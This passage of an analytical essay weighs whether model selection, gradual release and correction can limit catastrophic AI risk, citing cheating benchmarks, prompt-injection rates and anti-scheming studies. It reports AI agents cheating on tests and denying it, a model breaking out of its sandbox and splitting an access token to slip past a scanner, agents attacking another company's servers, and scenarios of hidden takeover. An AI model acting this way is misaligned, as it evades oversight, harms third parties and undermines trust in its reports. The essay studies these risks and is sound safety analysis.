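The ranking of the top models is uncertain. For Opus 5.5, Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the best and worst models is too large to be due to chance.

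The results partly support the selection reply, because newer models from the same company often did better. Anthropic's cheating rate fell from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5, and all of Google's Gemini 4 models cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Flash models are Google's faster, cheaper line, so the Google comparison is not quite like for like. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, so developers could not simply have trained their models on them.

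Yet xAI and Google both released models that cheated in more than half of the runs, so whatever checks these companies carried out did not prevent their release.

The results also depend on the test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that all five models it checked tried to cheat on hacking exercises. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports fairly similar rates for the five, from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Rogero cites a METR test in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early set of tasks. A buyer therefore cannot treat any of these percentages as the rate to expect in ordinary work.

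No one model is safest in every way. Gray Swan also measured prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, and Google's newest models were among the most resistant. Two of them, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, gave in to a series of 15 attacks 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, while Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did so 94.3% of the time, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). A company choosing an agent may have to decide which weakness matters more to it.

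### Can buyers see the difference, and do they pay for it?

Most public safety data comes from the developers themselves. InternetUA reports that Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes independent results will start a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety as well as ability. This is a recent version of the reply that choosing among models favours safe ones, and it depends on buyers having safety results to compare. Gray Swan funds its own public tests, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

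Without such tests, buyers have little evidence to judge a model by. They can't rely on asking a model whether it cheated, because the models AISI tested often failed to admit it when questioned afterwards. The models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Buyers can also prefer a faulty model, as users did when they gave the flattering version of GPT-4o good ratings.

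User complaints show which faults people notice. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, which an AI model sorted into overlapping categories. About 43% describe an agent doing more than the user wanted, and 17% describe destructive actions such as deleting files. Only 1.2% involve tampering with tests, and 0.4% involve hidden back doors. Nobody verified the reports, and the low figures for hidden faults may only mean that users rarely discover them. About 79% of the incidents did little or no lasting damage, while 3.4% did harm that was critical or impossible to undo, so most of these users had only a modest reason to change products.

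Even when a buyer notices a fault, the harm may fall on someone else. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent freed the space its user wanted by deleting a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, much of the harm likewise fell on a company that had nothing to do with the test.

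The mismatch is much greater for a catastrophe. A firm that picks a safer model lowers the risk for everyone by a tiny amount, but pays any extra price itself. If a rival's model causes the catastrophe, the careful firm suffers too. Customers therefore have much less reason to pay for a small reduction in a risk they share with everyone else than to stop using a coding agent that deletes their database.

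### When choosing reduces the danger

Choosing among models reduces catastrophic risk most clearly when a dangerous tendency also causes smaller failures that people can see. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view that cheating is a sign of such a tendency. If so, rejecting models that cheat at ordinary work also removes some that would do worse when more is at stake. Experiments on whether cheating spreads gave mixed results, so cheating is a useful but unreliable sign. Rejecting a careless agent is still worthwhile, since it can do serious damage without any hidden aim.

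Choosing among models hides faults when developers use the same signal to judge a model and to correct it. In Kouremetis's experiment, instructions against cheating cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to as little as 8.5%, though four models cheated more when told not to. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the systems that ran the test, so a developer who watched only for web searches would have overestimated the improvement.

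Developers can reduce this danger by keeping some tests out of training. When one of these tests reveals a fault, they can look for its cause in the training process instead of penalising the behaviour until the score improves. This is slower, and even a secret test gradually becomes less reliable with repeated attempts, as the ten reworked versions showed. Secret tests also help less with a model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them.

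Carlsmith worries that misaligned systems may look attractive to deploy. This worry also applies to choosing among models, since a model that is good at seeming safe has an advantage over one that is honest about its faults. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* objects to Pope and Belrose that people cannot give a mistake a thumbs-down, retrain the model and try again if the mistake kills them.

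## Can gradual release and correction keep the risk down?

Iterative deployment relies on people learning from mistakes small enough to survive. A developer releases successive systems gradually, watches how they behave and corrects faults before taking the next step. Defenders of this approach can accept that training sometimes produces unintended aims and that tests miss some of them. They expect people to notice such faults in use and fix them while the systems are still too weak to cause a catastrophe.

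### The case for learning from use

Sam Altman made OpenAI's case for gradual release in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do most of the work people do. Altman wrote that what looks right in theory often turns out strangely in practice, so deploying weaker systems first would reduce the number of "one shot to get it right" situations. He added that OpenAI would change its plans if the dangers of deployment came to outweigh the benefits.

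OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) argues that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The company once expected AGI to arrive suddenly, and in 2019 it held back GPT-2 out of caution. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, so each system can teach developers how to make the next one safe. OpenAI also warns against assuming that current training produces aligned models by default, and says it may limit some future models to trusted users or closed environments.

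Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2. According to Fortune (2025), he thought the statement inclined OpenAI to release a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Such evidence would be hard to get for a fault that people expect to discover only after release.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely less on developers. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish advances in AI methods from the slower work of building products and changing how organisations operate. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign them around it. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan likewise expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system would have to prove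 reliable in minor jobs before anyone gave it critical ones, so one that badly misread its instructions would fail early.

One example is a tool that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in its maker's tests, but ordinary use in hospitals revealed that it missed two-thirds of cases, a failure nobody intended. One of the signals it had learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is of little use for an early warning.

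Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say institutions will have to react nimbly to effects nobody can foresee. But in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they acknowledge that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. A misaligned model with network access can too, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before any customer had used the main model involved. In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call governments' record on resilience underwhelming and note that many schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended.

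For gradual correction to prevent a catastrophe, five conditions have to hold:

1. Faults show themselves, and someone who can act recognises them.
2. The harm is limited when they do.
3. Developers can find the cause.
4. The repair works in situations unlike the original failure.
5. Correction keeps up with the growth of capability.

### Do faults show themselves?

One of the best examples of gradual release and correction working is the internal deployment that OpenAI shut down after the model escaped its sandbox. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company built the model to work alone for very long periods. Staff told it to post the results of one exercise only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the exercise's instructions said to submit them to a public website. The model followed the exercise's instructions, spending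 an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox so that it could submit the results there. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

In another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. A scanner blocked the attempt after recognising an access token, so the model split the token in two and reassembled it where the scanner would not detect it. OpenAI's tests before this deployment had missed such behaviour.

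OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. After several weeks of renewed use, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get round the safeguards.

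OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day it linked other agents of its own to the attack on Hugging Face. Those agents had also shown warning signs, but the company did not contain them in time. OpenAI dates the first message on the agents' improvised message board to 12 May, two months before the attack.

Outsiders can learn only from the faults they hear about. In September, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reported evidence that another group of OpenAI agents had taken over a page on a German wiki, and that OpenAI had not disclosed it.

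Some faults may also become harder to see. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that the company monitors its models mainly by reading their written reasoning. OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise that reasoning in training, so that models have no direct incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki says this method is becoming less dependable because models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages that developers do have to supervise, are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing it down.

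### How much does safe use prove?

Each safe use of a system is some evidence that the next will be safe too. But by Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees a million safe uses should expect only about an even chance that the next million will all be safe.

Developers usually know something about a system before they release it. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021) asked in *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation* how much this knowledge helps when a company introduces self-driving cars cautiously. They used conservative Bayesian inference, in which engineers state only the prior confidence they can justify and assume the worst about everything else.

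A simplified example shows the effect. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a system is free of a certain kind of fault. If the fault is present, it causes a failure with some unknown probability *p* per use. If the uses are independent, the chance that the next *m* will be safe after *n* safe ones is

[0.9 + 0.1(1 − *p*)^(*n*+*m*)] / [0.9 + 0.1(1 − *p*)^*n*].

The engineers then choose the value of *p* that makes this as low as possible. A very high *p* would probably have caused a failure already, and a very low one would be unlikely to cause one soon. If the engineers plan to use the system as many times as they already have, the worst value is one that had about an even chance of causing no failure so far.

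| Further use planned | Chance of no failure, with no prior opinion | Minimum chance of no failure, if 90% sure beforehand that the fault is absent |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth as much as before | 91% | 99.6% |
| As much again | 50% | 97.4% |
| Ten times as much | 9% | 92.7% |

The figures support starting small and expanding as the safe record grows, and Bishop and colleagues found this practice sound in the right circumstances. But most of the reassurance in the last column comes from the initial 90%, which needs separate evidence. That evidence is weak for current AI models, as METR found when it reviewed the evidence from Anthropic.

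The calculation also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. A new model has no record of its own, although a similar predecessor's record is some evidence of how it will behave. If a model behaves well only until it has a chance to seize power, its probability of failure is not constant. A long safe record may then show only that it has not had the chance.

Rare faults limit what correction can achieve even in ordinary software. Edward Adams of IBM studied fault records from several of the company's large programs in *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984). About a third of the faults would each occur on a single machine roughly once in 5,000 years. A small share of the faults caused most of the problems customers noticed.

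Early progress in fixing faults can be misleading. In an invented example, a program has one fault that causes a failure in 1 use in 10,000, and a thousand others that each cause a failure in 1 use in 100 million. Fixing the common fault removes about 91% of all failures. Fixing one of the rare faults then removes only a thousandth of the remaining failures. If the rare faults are the dangerous ones, fixing the common fault has hardly reduced the danger.

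### Is the harm limited, and can developers find the cause?

A developer can withdraw a model it hosts, as OpenAI did with the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, but it cannot always undo what the model has done. OpenAI quickly closed a public submission made by its long-running model, but other participants had already seen the new training method in it, and six successive record-breaking entries cited it. This did no harm, but instructions for making a weapon could spread in the same way.

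OpenAI now tries to stop harmful actions as they happen. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), simple detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. The company estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing used to run the models it monitors. Competitors who skip it can run more models for the same money.

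Finding the cause of a fault is harder than stopping it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched its training records and found that agents had sent one another more unauthorised messages as one training run went on. It believes this behaviour grew out of training in which agents were meant to work together. The explanation is plausible and gives the company something to change. But OpenAI says only that its training "may have contributed" to the agents' habit of probing the systems around them. Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning behind its models' attacks.

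Pachocki describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them. He thinks researchers are unlikely to soon develop a satisfactory theory of how models generalise, at least without help from more powerful AI. Developers can still make progress by changing the training and measuring again, but without a theory they have to rely on measurement to judge whether a repair will work elsewhere.

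### Do repairs generalise?

The best-known experiment on this question is *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. They tried to reduce covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test, by giving models written principles against them and training the models to reason about those principles before acting.

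They then tested the models in more than 180 situations, across 26 tests very different from the training, and the improvement carried over. OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 13% of cases before the training and 0.4% afterwards. For the smaller o4-mini, the rate fell from 8.7% to 0.3%.

Schoen and colleagues did not claim to have solved the problem. The models often wrote that they might be in a test, and this awareness made them less likely to act covertly, so it may explain part of the fall in covert actions. The training largely stopped models from pursuing a hidden goal the researchers had given them earlier, but further probing still found misbehaviour. The study did not address models that set out to deceive their trainers. It also depended on human-readable reasoning, which Pachocki now expects to become less reliable.

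Comparisons between model generations also show large improvements. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, it estimated how often models answered deceptively in typical ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported a test based on the Hugging Face attack. The test gave models the hardest hacking exercises and a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead.

| What OpenAI measured | Earlier model | Later model |
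|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers in typical conversations | o3: 4.8% | GPT-5: 2.1% |
| Attempts to attack off-limits systems | GPT-5.6 Sol: 56% | GPT-6 Astra: none |

GPT-6 Astra also never tried to bypass a safety reviewer that had rejected one of its actions. It still solved some of the hacking exercises without cheating, so it did not improve just by giving up. These results are impressive for a model that is better at hacking than its predecessor.

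But OpenAI based the hacking test on a known incident, after working on the same kind of fault in training. It ran the models in a simulation without their usual cyber safeguards, so neither 56% nor zero is the rate to expect in ordinary use. A test with no failures also puts only an upper limit on how often failures occur. Gray Swan's finding that newer models from Anthropic and Google mostly cheat less is more independent, because Gray Swan is an outside company and used private questions.

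The attack on Hugging Face shows that good behaviour can generalise unevenly. Agents that were breaking into another company's servers objected to emailing a dataset's owner under false pretences. Pachocki says they kept to the limit on manipulating people but ignored the spirit of values they had learned in other settings. He considers GPT-6 Astra much better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but warns that progress on alignment may not outpace progress in general ability by enough.

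### Could the first serious failure be the last?

Yudkowsky and Soares think gradual correction fails when it matters most. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that engineers can experiment only before an AI system could overpower humanity, but their methods have to work after that point. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot bring back for repairs if something breaks in flight.

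Yudkowsky and Soares argue partly that nobody would survive to correct the failure, and partly that the most important situation, in which a system could really win, can't arise in any earlier trial. Their organisation, MIRI, draws the practical conclusion in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* that if there is a decent chance that superintelligence would cause human extinction, developers should wait until they know how to build it without that happening.

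Karnofsky's story *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* describes how a series of successful repairs could lead to such a failure in a world that does little to prepare. Early customer service systems give false or offensive answers. Companies train them to behave better, complaints become rarer, and some people conclude that the market takes care of safety. Later, more capable systems fake research data and steal money. Companies train against that too, and the incidents decline again.

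By then, however, the systems have learned to avoid doing anything that people might eventually discover. In one exchange, an executive points to a chart showing incidents becoming rarer as the systems grow more powerful, and concludes that a big enough model would have none. A colleague replies that the systems may be getting better at not being caught, which would also fit the chart.

A system may behave well while people are in charge, and no straightforward test can show what it would do if they weren't. Karnofsky calls this the King Lear problem, after the king who had to judge how his daughters would treat him once he had given up his power.

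Ajeya Cotra worries that this could happen soon. In August 2026 she wrote that the Hugging Face attack felt more than halfway from the reward hacks publicly known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expected that within another six months leading agents would probably be able to run a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. They could disable the systems meant to detect them and recruit newer models while the company handed over more and more of its work. Cotra thinks the attack may have been the last clear warning. Its agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and agents trying to fool human investigators could have covered their tracks much better. A company could also play down what it found.

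Her estimate of how far the attack had gone is a personal judgement about something nobody can measure. The agents also had no plan to take power. Giving similar agents a lasting aim of their own would be a large further step.

The researcher Paul Christiano answered the general objection in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky. He agrees that alignment has to work the first time failure would be fatal, but denies that developers can learn nothing useful from earlier failures. The Hugging Face attack supports his view, since it revealed agents that coordinated and tampered with records while people could still shut them down and study what they had written. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that such lessons may not carry over to a far more capable system. How much carries over probably depends on how different that system is from the last one people understood.

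Narayanan and Kapoor reply that intelligence alone does not give a system power. People can withhold permissions, keep critical decisions for themselves and rely on many separate defences. These measures would help against a system somewhat more capable than today's, even if people misread its motives. Withholding permissions is less effective against a system that can break into well-protected computers, because it may be able to take the permissions it was denied. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, given the right tools and access, can already find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

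Developers can also look for evidence that distinguishes between Karnofsky's two explanations. A fall in incidents is more convincing if it also appears in tests not used in training, in the model's internal activity, and in real use where the model has no sign that anyone is checking. Such evidence would not establish what a system would do if it had a real chance of taking control, but it would make a hidden fault less likely.

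### Is correction fast enough?

A model's faults are a better guide to its successor's if the successor is only slightly more capable. METR measures one kind of capability by a model's task horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR (2026) had found a doubling time of around seven months in its original analysis of 2019 to 2025. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

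With a doubling time of *d* months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. In a year, it grows by a factor of about 3.3 at the old pace and about 10 at the new one. OpenAI identified its agents' connection to the Hugging Face attack about eight weeks after its staff noticed the first signs. At the new pace, horizons grow by roughly 40% in that time. Some customers could use a sycophantic GPT-4o for more than ten months, long enough for horizons to grow sevenfold at that pace.

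The doubling time seems fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous researcher ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

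Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that such results describe real work. Naam used data from inside OpenAI and Google to check forecasts, based on METR's measure, of how long a task models can complete 80% of the time. The forecasts were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. The horizon inside OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If Naam is right, developers have more time than METR's trend suggests. But an agent that is unreliable at a researcher's daily work can still be dangerous, as the hacking agents were, because an attack needs to succeed only once.

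AI may also be speeding up its own development. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises METR's study of Anthropic (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI). METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably explained most of the increase. METR cautioned that much of the evidence it could not publish had more than one plausible interpretation. Kahn reports that by mid-August, AI agents at OpenAI did 3.1 workdays of effort for each day of human research.

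The same agents could speed up safety research, so faster progress does not necessarily outpace correction. Pachocki wants to use them this way, but he also says that current methods improve easily measured skills faster than hard-to-measure ones. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI had already described safety as harder to measure, and so harder to improve, than solving mathematics problems. Unless researchers find better measures, automated research could widen the gap between capabilities and safety.

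Pachocki concludes that no AI company has made enough progress on alignment and monitoring to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He thinks the best argument for building smarter models quickly is that people will need them for defence against other AI, but he rejects racing ahead at all costs. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share minimum safety standards, and wants governments to coordinate internationally. Yet the company where he is chief scientist aims, according to Kahn, to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

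OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Fortune (2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI also held back its largest training run until 28 August, when new safety requirements were in place. The two-week pause was only about an eighth of METR's doubling time, but it let OpenAI repair weaknesses it already knew about. Finding unknown weaknesses could take much longer, and no one can say in advance how long.

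## How does risk add up over many developers, models and generations?

Even if correction keeps the risk of each release small, the risks add up as developers keep releasing new models. If each release had an independent 0.1% chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 releases would be about 9.5%.

The risk per release may change, because better safety work could lower it and greater capability could raise it. The table shows the total risk if developers make 20 releases in each generation of models and every release in the first generation carries a risk of 0.1%.

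| Generations so far | Risk per release halves each generation | Risk per release stays at 0.1% | Risk per release doubles each generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 3.4% | 5.8% | 13% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 9.5% | 46% |
| 10 | 3.9% | 18% | Almost 100% |

These inputs are only illustrations. Nobody has measured the risk per release, or whether it is rising or falling.

When the individual risks are small, the chance of at least one catastrophe is roughly 1 − e^(−*S*), where *S* is the sum of the risks of all the releases. If the risk per release halves each generation, successive generations add 2%, 1%, 0.5% and so on to *S*. *S* then never exceeds 4%, so the chance of a catastrophe stays below 4%. If the risk per release stays at 0.1%, *S* grows without limit and a catastrophe eventually becomes almost certain. The same happens if the risk per release halves each generation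 but the number of releases doubles, because each generation still adds 2%.

Someone who is 90% confident that the risk halves each generation, but allows a 10% chance that it doubles, should estimate the total risk after five generations at about 8%. More than half of that comes from the possibility that the risk doubles.

### One gamble or many?

These totals assume that releases fail independently. In a correlated failure, several systems fail together because they share a flaw, a method or an origin. Suppose again that each of 100 releases has a 0.1% chance of failing.

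| How the releases are related | Chance that at least one fails | Chance that at least ten fail |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 9.5% | Practically zero |
| Ten families of ten, with each family failing together | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| All 100 share the same possible flaw | 0.1% | 0.1% |

When AI systems share a flaw instead of failing independently, at least one failure is less likely, but a failure that does occur affects many more systems. This correlation reduces the danger if a single misaligned system could overpower everyone, but increases it if other systems would normally help people contain the misaligned one, because those systems may have the same flaw.

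Correlation also makes a good record less reassuring. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, a 2013 working paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas discuss why bold innovation seems to have succeeded so often in history. They suggest that if the outcomes were correlated, humanity may in effect have won a single bet that many people took part in. Likewise, a hundred safe releases that all rely on the same training method might be much weaker evidence of safety than a hundred independent successes.

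### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

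Some of this agreement may arise only because one wrong answer was more tempting than the others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this in a study of 38 models on ten sets of questions. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were. They then scored agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. They also measured how similar two models' writing was by testing how well a compression program could exploit patterns common to both. Average agreement was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Choosing models whose writing differs may therefore reduce shared failures, but even the least similar pairs failed together more often than chance would predict.

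In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions were also correlated, at 0.74 to 0.82. But an event that surprises everyone will produce correlated errors even among forecasters who have nothing else in common.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 programmers at two universities each write the same missile-defence program, and the programs failed together far more often than independent ones would have. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents, using various models and three programming languages. In a million random tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures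 came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the instructions.

Even so, combining the programs helped. When Ron and colleagues let three of them vote on each answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. Voting looked much worse in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The first study compares voting with the average program, while the second compares it with the best model. A vote can beat a typical model and still lose to the best one, which people may not be able to identify in advance.

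All of these experiments measured mistakes, not unintended aims. Models seem to differ more in their tendency to cheat, since Gray Swan found rates from 0.8% to 62.8%. So it would be wrong either to treat all models as one shared risk or to multiply their risks as if they were independent.

### Can one model pass its faults to another?

In distillation, one model, the student, learns from another, the teacher. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that the student can acquire the teacher's traits even from material unrelated to those traits, which they called subliminal learning.

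*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Researchers tell the teacher that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They throw out any answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format, and fine-tune the student on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes says cats. Cloud and colleagues found that misalignment could pass to a student in the same way, through numbers, computer code or written reasoning.

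Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to shared starting weights. If the teacher and student began with the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher on any subject tends to move its weights in the direction the teacher's had moved. The student can therefore pick up the trait even if the subject is unrelated to it. The researchers did not find the effect between models with different starting weights, which suggested that faults would spread within a family of models but not between companies.

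Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) complicated this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They trained small models on numbers generated by teacher models with a favourite animal, and compared them with controls whose teachers had no such preference. When teacher and student started as the same Pythia model, 97% of the students showed a stronger preference than any control, and the median increase among those students was 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. Traits could also pass between models of different sizes and designs. Faults can therefore spread between families of models, but the effect in these experiments was usually much weaker.

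Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning is fragile even within a model family. In one experiment, training a student on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves raised the chance that the student would name wolves from about 9% to 50%. Removing the standing instructions used in training cut this to about 13%. The effect also disappeared when the researchers adjusted all the student's weights instead of training a small add-on. Tang and colleagues did see the effect with all the weights adjusted, though in a much smaller model.

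The results for misalignment are more worrying. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B to give bad answers on medicine or sport. They had these models answer harmless questions, used another AI model to filter out misaligned answers, and trained fresh copies of the original model on the rest.

| Model | Misaligned answers |
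|---|---|
| Original model | 6.7% |
| Misaligned teachers | 83.3% |
| Students trained on the filtered answers | 57.6% |
| Students trained on the teachers' answers to maths problems | 25.6% |

A developer who checks only the content of the training data could therefore miss the problem. But the researchers made these teachers much worse than any developer would knowingly use, and the students started from the same model as their teachers. Training on an aligned teacher's answers also made misaligned students behave almost as well as the original model.

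If a company uses each model to help train the next, successive generations are less independent because traits can be passed on. An undetected fault may survive several generations, so the risk per release may not fall as fast as the company expects. Good behaviour may also carry over if the first model is well aligned.

### The unilateralist's curse

Developers who share no flaws still face a problem if each decides alone whether to release a dangerous system. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that when any member of a group can act alone, the group acts too often, even if everyone wants only the common good, because the most optimistic member decides for everyone. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many others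 could have introduced rabbits but had not.

In their model, an action has a true value *V*, which is negative if the action would do more harm than good. Each of *N* people estimates the value as *V* plus an independent random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that an error is less than *x*. The chance that one person wrongly approves a harmful action is

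*p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*),

and the chance that at least one of them does is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*.

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and *V* is −1. One person has about a 16% chance of acting wrongly. The chance that at least one person does is about 50% in a group of four and about 58% in a group of five. Each estimate is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, but the most optimistic one determines whether anyone acts.

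Suppose that ten well-meaning developers each have a dangerous system, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases its system is about 40%. This calculation assumes that the systems are dangerous and leaves out what happens after release, so 40% is not the chance of catastrophe. But it shows how a group of careful developers can release a dangerous system even though each one is unlikely to make that mistake.

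### Would rational developers allow for this?

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg themselves discuss a reply. Sensible bidders at an auction know that the winner has probably overestimated the prize's value, so they bid less. A developer could likewise ask what it would mean if it were the only one willing to release a system.

Suppose that three developers have the same system, which is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and that each has a test that is right 75% of the time. A developer whose test indicates safety would be 75% confident that the system is safe. But her decision matters only if the other two hold back. If they hold back because their tests indicate danger, two of the three tests indicate danger, and the chance that the system is safe is only 25%, so she should hold back too.

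Each developer should demand stronger evidence than a lone developer would need, rather than never releasing anything. If no developer ever releases anything, the fact that the others hold back is no evidence about their test results. In one version of the model, where the true values and the errors are both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, two people should each act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and four only if it exceeds 1.

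Raising the threshold for release works well in this model. With four people and a true value of −1, it lowers the chance of a wrong release from about 50% to 9%. If the true value is +1, the chance that somebody releases is still about 94%.

Rationality therefore greatly reduces the curse, but real developers may not be that rational. Each would need to know roughly how many others face the same choice, how accurate their judgements are, and how they will reason. A rival may also hold back only because its model is not ready, so its delay is not always evidence that release is unsafe. And competition gives each developer a reason to demand less evidence rather than more. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg doubt that people can usually make such calculations.

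They also suggest that developers could share their evidence before deciding, though this takes time and may reveal secrets, and people can still disagree afterwards. Developers could also keep their own opinions but defer to the group by following existing rules, holding a majority vote, or imagining how such a vote would go. In 1974 American microbiologists paused research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety, and a conference agreed on guidelines the following year.

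In the example of ten developers, a majority vote would reduce the chance of a wrong release from 40% to about 3 in a million if their errors were independent and everyone obeyed the result. If all ten relied on the same misleading test, the chance would be 5% with or without a vote. A vote is therefore much more useful when developers test their systems in different ways.

Deferring to a majority can also prevent good actions. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War even though most colleagues with access presumably disagreed. But they say that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that a wider vote might have supported Ellsberg.

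Armstrong (2016), another Oxford researcher, accepts the model in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* but thinks institutions often keep the curse under control. For example, a researcher can safely propose a promising but doubtful drug because later trials exist to catch its dangers. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and considers future AI an example of all three.

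### How many developers are there?

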